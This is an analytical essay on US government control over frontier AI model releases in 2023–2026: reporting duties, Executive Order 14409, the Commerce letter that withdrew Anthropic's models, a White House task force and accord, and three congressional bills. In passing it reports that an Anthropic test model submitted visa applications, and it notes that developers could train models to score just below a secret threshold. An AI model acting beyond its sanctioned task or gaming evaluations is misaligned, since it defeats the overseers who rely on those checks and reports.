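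Export controls on AI chips are weaker evidence against the parallel with internet platforms than their severity suggests. They show that Washington treats AI hardware as a strategic good, which it never did with news feeds, and the bargaining over the H20 and H200 chips illustrates the executive discretion that Conner and Cato object to. But the controls restrict the chip seller and its foreign customers, not American developers' decisions about their models. Export law can still affect those developers because it also covers giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is how it came to affect Anthropic's models in June 2026.

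## Government control over the release of models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the law behind the chip controls to push two Anthropic models off the market, ten days after President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI. This was the department's most forceful intervention against a frontier developer, and no internet platform faced anything similar between 2005 and 2016. But the government published no rule that the models had broken, and in December it still had not published the framework it uses to review new models.

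### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed the first binding federal duty on frontier developers. A company training a large enough model, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, its measures to protect the model weights from theft, and the results of any tests in which people had tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

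A president needs a statute to require companies to provide information, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed it during the Korean War, and one provision lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that national defense depends on. Willfully refusing is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Critics objected that a law meant for wartime production was a poor basis for supervising software. They had a point about the law's purpose, but Biden asked only for information, which the provision covers.

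The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. That threshold was several times the usual estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, and no publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so officials could learn about a powerful model before it was built.

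Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not say which tests a developer had to run, and officials could not delay a release because of what a developer reported. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect reports every quarter, but it had not finished that rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty ended with the order, but California and other states later copied its computing threshold into their frontier AI laws.

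### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration did not replace the duty for more than a year. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials dismissed AI's national security risks for months, and that their statements and actions changed remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It begins with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order concerns defending computer systems, including through a clearinghouse, organized by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws.

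The part about frontier models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for such 60-day tasks. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main model testers, had only a consulting role.

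The first task was to create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks and similar work. Officials would use this process to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold and become a "covered frontier model". Developers would see the assessments only "as appropriate".

The second was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. For example, if a developer handed over a covered model on September 1, officials could study it until October 1, and then selected banks or utilities might start using it to find flaws in their own systems.

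Biden's threshold was public, and developers could calculate whether they had reached it. Trump's is secret, but it measures something closer to the danger, so it could catch a small, efficient model that Biden's would have missed. There is good reason for some of the secrecy, because attackers could learn from a published cyber test what the government is worried about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But Trump's threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

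The clause on licensing is narrower than it sounds. Nothing in the section on frontier models may be read to "authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An agency therefore can't cite that section as its authority for requiring a license, but the clause doesn't prevent it from requiring one under another law, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by statute. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced into the voluntary framework could not sue on the ground that Trump had promised not to license AI.

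### The abandoned May draft

The usual account is that lobbying cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Both Defense One and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) contrast the signed order with earlier drafts.

But an editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Both accounts can be true, because a draft that said 90 days instead of 30 could still be nearly identical to the signed text, or the 90 days may come from an earlier version.

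### Eighteen days in June

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before foreign nationals, including those in the United States, could access its Fable and Mythos models. Someone had reported a weakness in the models' safeguards. An online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship, so it is very hard to block only foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, including for Americans.

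The department's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind its controls on commercial goods and technology. Officials can require a license by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule first. They had stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China this way in August 2022 and again in April 2025. Applying the method to a chatbot was a much bigger step, because an exported chip crosses a border, while the user of an online model only sends and receives text and the weights stay on the company's computers. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as an export.

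The 2018 act contains a slower procedure for new technologies. The president is supposed to identify them through a process that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments, and the public can comment. The letter to Anthropic skipped public comment and, reportedly, interagency review. A published rule might already have been in place if the administration had kept the Biden-era diffusion rule, which set security conditions for exporting model weights.

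The government reversed itself on June 30, and Fable and Mythos returned the next day. Cato complained that nobody knew during this period what would make the models safe enough. That complaint applies to their return as well as their removal, because officials did not publish a standard that the models had failed on June 12 and met by June 30.

The administration justified the order on national security grounds, and a reported weakness in the safeguards of a model that finds thousands of software flaws is a serious matter. The administration's critics saw the order as an arbitrary action against a company already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic complied, but the draft bill it circulated later in the year would have prevented another such order.

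Within two weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the government's request. OpenAI's president was a large donor to Trump's super PAC, so this is some evidence against the theory that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. The government treated OpenAI more gently, but that may reflect timing. Fable and Mythos were already in use, so restricting them meant interrupting a service, whereas GPT-5.6 had not yet come out.

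The two cases together explain why people call the system de facto licensing, whatever the order of June 2 says about voluntary cooperation.

### A framework nobody can read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August, roughly on schedule. Conner pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know who had access to the document, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute has been finding vulnerabilities in American models before their release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

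There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, but officials could, without helping hackers, publish the rest of the framework, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision, what a developer can do if it disagrees and how officials choose trusted partners. Drug regulators protect companies' trade secrets and still publish their procedures.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Responsibility for AI policy has since moved toward a new White House task force. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on October 4, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and former venture capitalist Scott Kupor.

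Congress did not create the task force and has given it no powers of its own. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first act was to ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

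The task force's leaders nevertheless sounded like regulators when they learned that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. They warned all AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and failures of their safeguards. No statute requires companies to use it, and the task force cannot fine those that fail to report.

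But the SI Force's members have other jobs. Ferguson's agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when the warning went out. Michael's department is a very large customer, and it had shown with Anthropic that it was willing to treat a supplier as a security risk. A company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident to the SI Force has to consider what the group's leaders could do in their other jobs. That probably makes the warning effective, but any penalty might come from an agency with a different legal purpose, and the company might never learn for certain why it was being punished.

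### The December 31 deadline

The task force also oversees the White House accord of September 29, a set of promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the promises as voluntary. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

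The six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have until December 31 to hire external auditors. By January 31, Stan reports, each company will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The White House published the commitments through an account on X, which one of the signatories owns.

The auditors will check each company against standards the company writes for itself, and those standards are not due until a month after the auditors are. A firm hired in December could usefully report whether a developer's security matches the developer's own description, but not whether that security is good enough, because nobody in government has defined what "good enough" means.

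So the government held a model back in June without a public standard, and in December it asked the companies to write their own.

### Three bills for a federal regulator

Congress could replace both arrangements with a statute. Each of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would do so through a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
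|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What standards apply | No binding federal safety standards | The conditions for federal approval | Safety standards set by the government |
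| Who can block | The government, if a model is dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Approval needed before every release | No | Yes | Developers must pass tests before internal or public use |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill in July with three sponsors from each party. That version already let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. That change may have lost the bill its Republican support, since Obernolte is not formally sponsoring the new version, although Trahan says they are still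 talking.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what the administration already does. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect formalizing the current approach. Putting that requirement into law would help developers who want clear rules and anyone worried that officials favor some companies over others. It would also make permanent a system that free-market groups dislike in any form.

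The SAFE AI Act is the strictest proposal. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft ready about two weeks later. The draft would require testing before internal use, which matters because a rule about public release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were not yet on sale. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

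Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues worry that 18 months is too long to wait given the pace of AI. Another problem is that, during those months, the secretary could stop a model before the government had written the safety standards it was meant to satisfy, much as happened in June 2026, but with the explicit consent of Congress.

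All three bills also place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. Officials have already asked staff at CAISI, which is in the same department, to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Giving the Commerce Secretary the same discretion by statute would make it lawful but no less political. Clear grounds for blocking a model, a duty to publish reasons and a quick appeal to a court would do more to prevent abuse than the choice of who runs the tests.

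### Deference, discretion and the courts

The government did not defer to Anthropic in June 2026. It used a power it had, which considerably harmed the company. Anyone who argues that federal policy since then repeats the deference shown to internet platforms has to account for those 18 days.

The June controls don't show that the models were under legal control, because they did little of what rules normally do. Rules normally tell a company what it must do before it acts, let outsiders check whether it complied, and give a judge something to apply in a dispute. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export act from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would probably have needed a constitutional argument to win in court. OpenAI had even weaker grounds for a challenge because it had agreed to a request.

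In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing on constitutional grounds, suing for the right to publish an encryption program without a license. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and no judicial review. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. The precedent is therefore weak, and Bernstein wanted to publish source code, which is closer to speech than selling access to a model. But the panel's objections to encryption licensing largely apply to the June letter too.

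People outside the company also have difficulty challenging informal pressure. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Murthy v. Missouri, a case in which two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The users could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. A business that lost access to GPT-5.6 for several weeks would have much the same trouble proving who made that decision. The government has therefore used informal requests with platforms too, though mostly after 2016.

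Discretion is reasonable as an emergency measure. In June the government faced a new kind of model and a reported flaw, with no law written for the situation, and waiting for a rule might have taken a year. It corrected its decision within three weeks, faster than Congress has corrected any of its policy on platforms, and Collingridge would have approved of how easy the decision was to undo. This defense gets weaker with each month that the framework exists and stays secret, because officials can no longer say they have had no time to write rules.

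Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government is controlling releases or deferring to developers. When a new model comes out, the public has no record of whether officials tested it thoroughly and asked for changes, glanced at a summary, or never looked at it.

The June events are better described as government control with little law behind it than as regulation, and the two can have very different results for the same company. Anthropic had to withdraw its best models in June because of an order it could barely contest, but by January 31 it is due to be operating under minimum safety standards that it has written itself.
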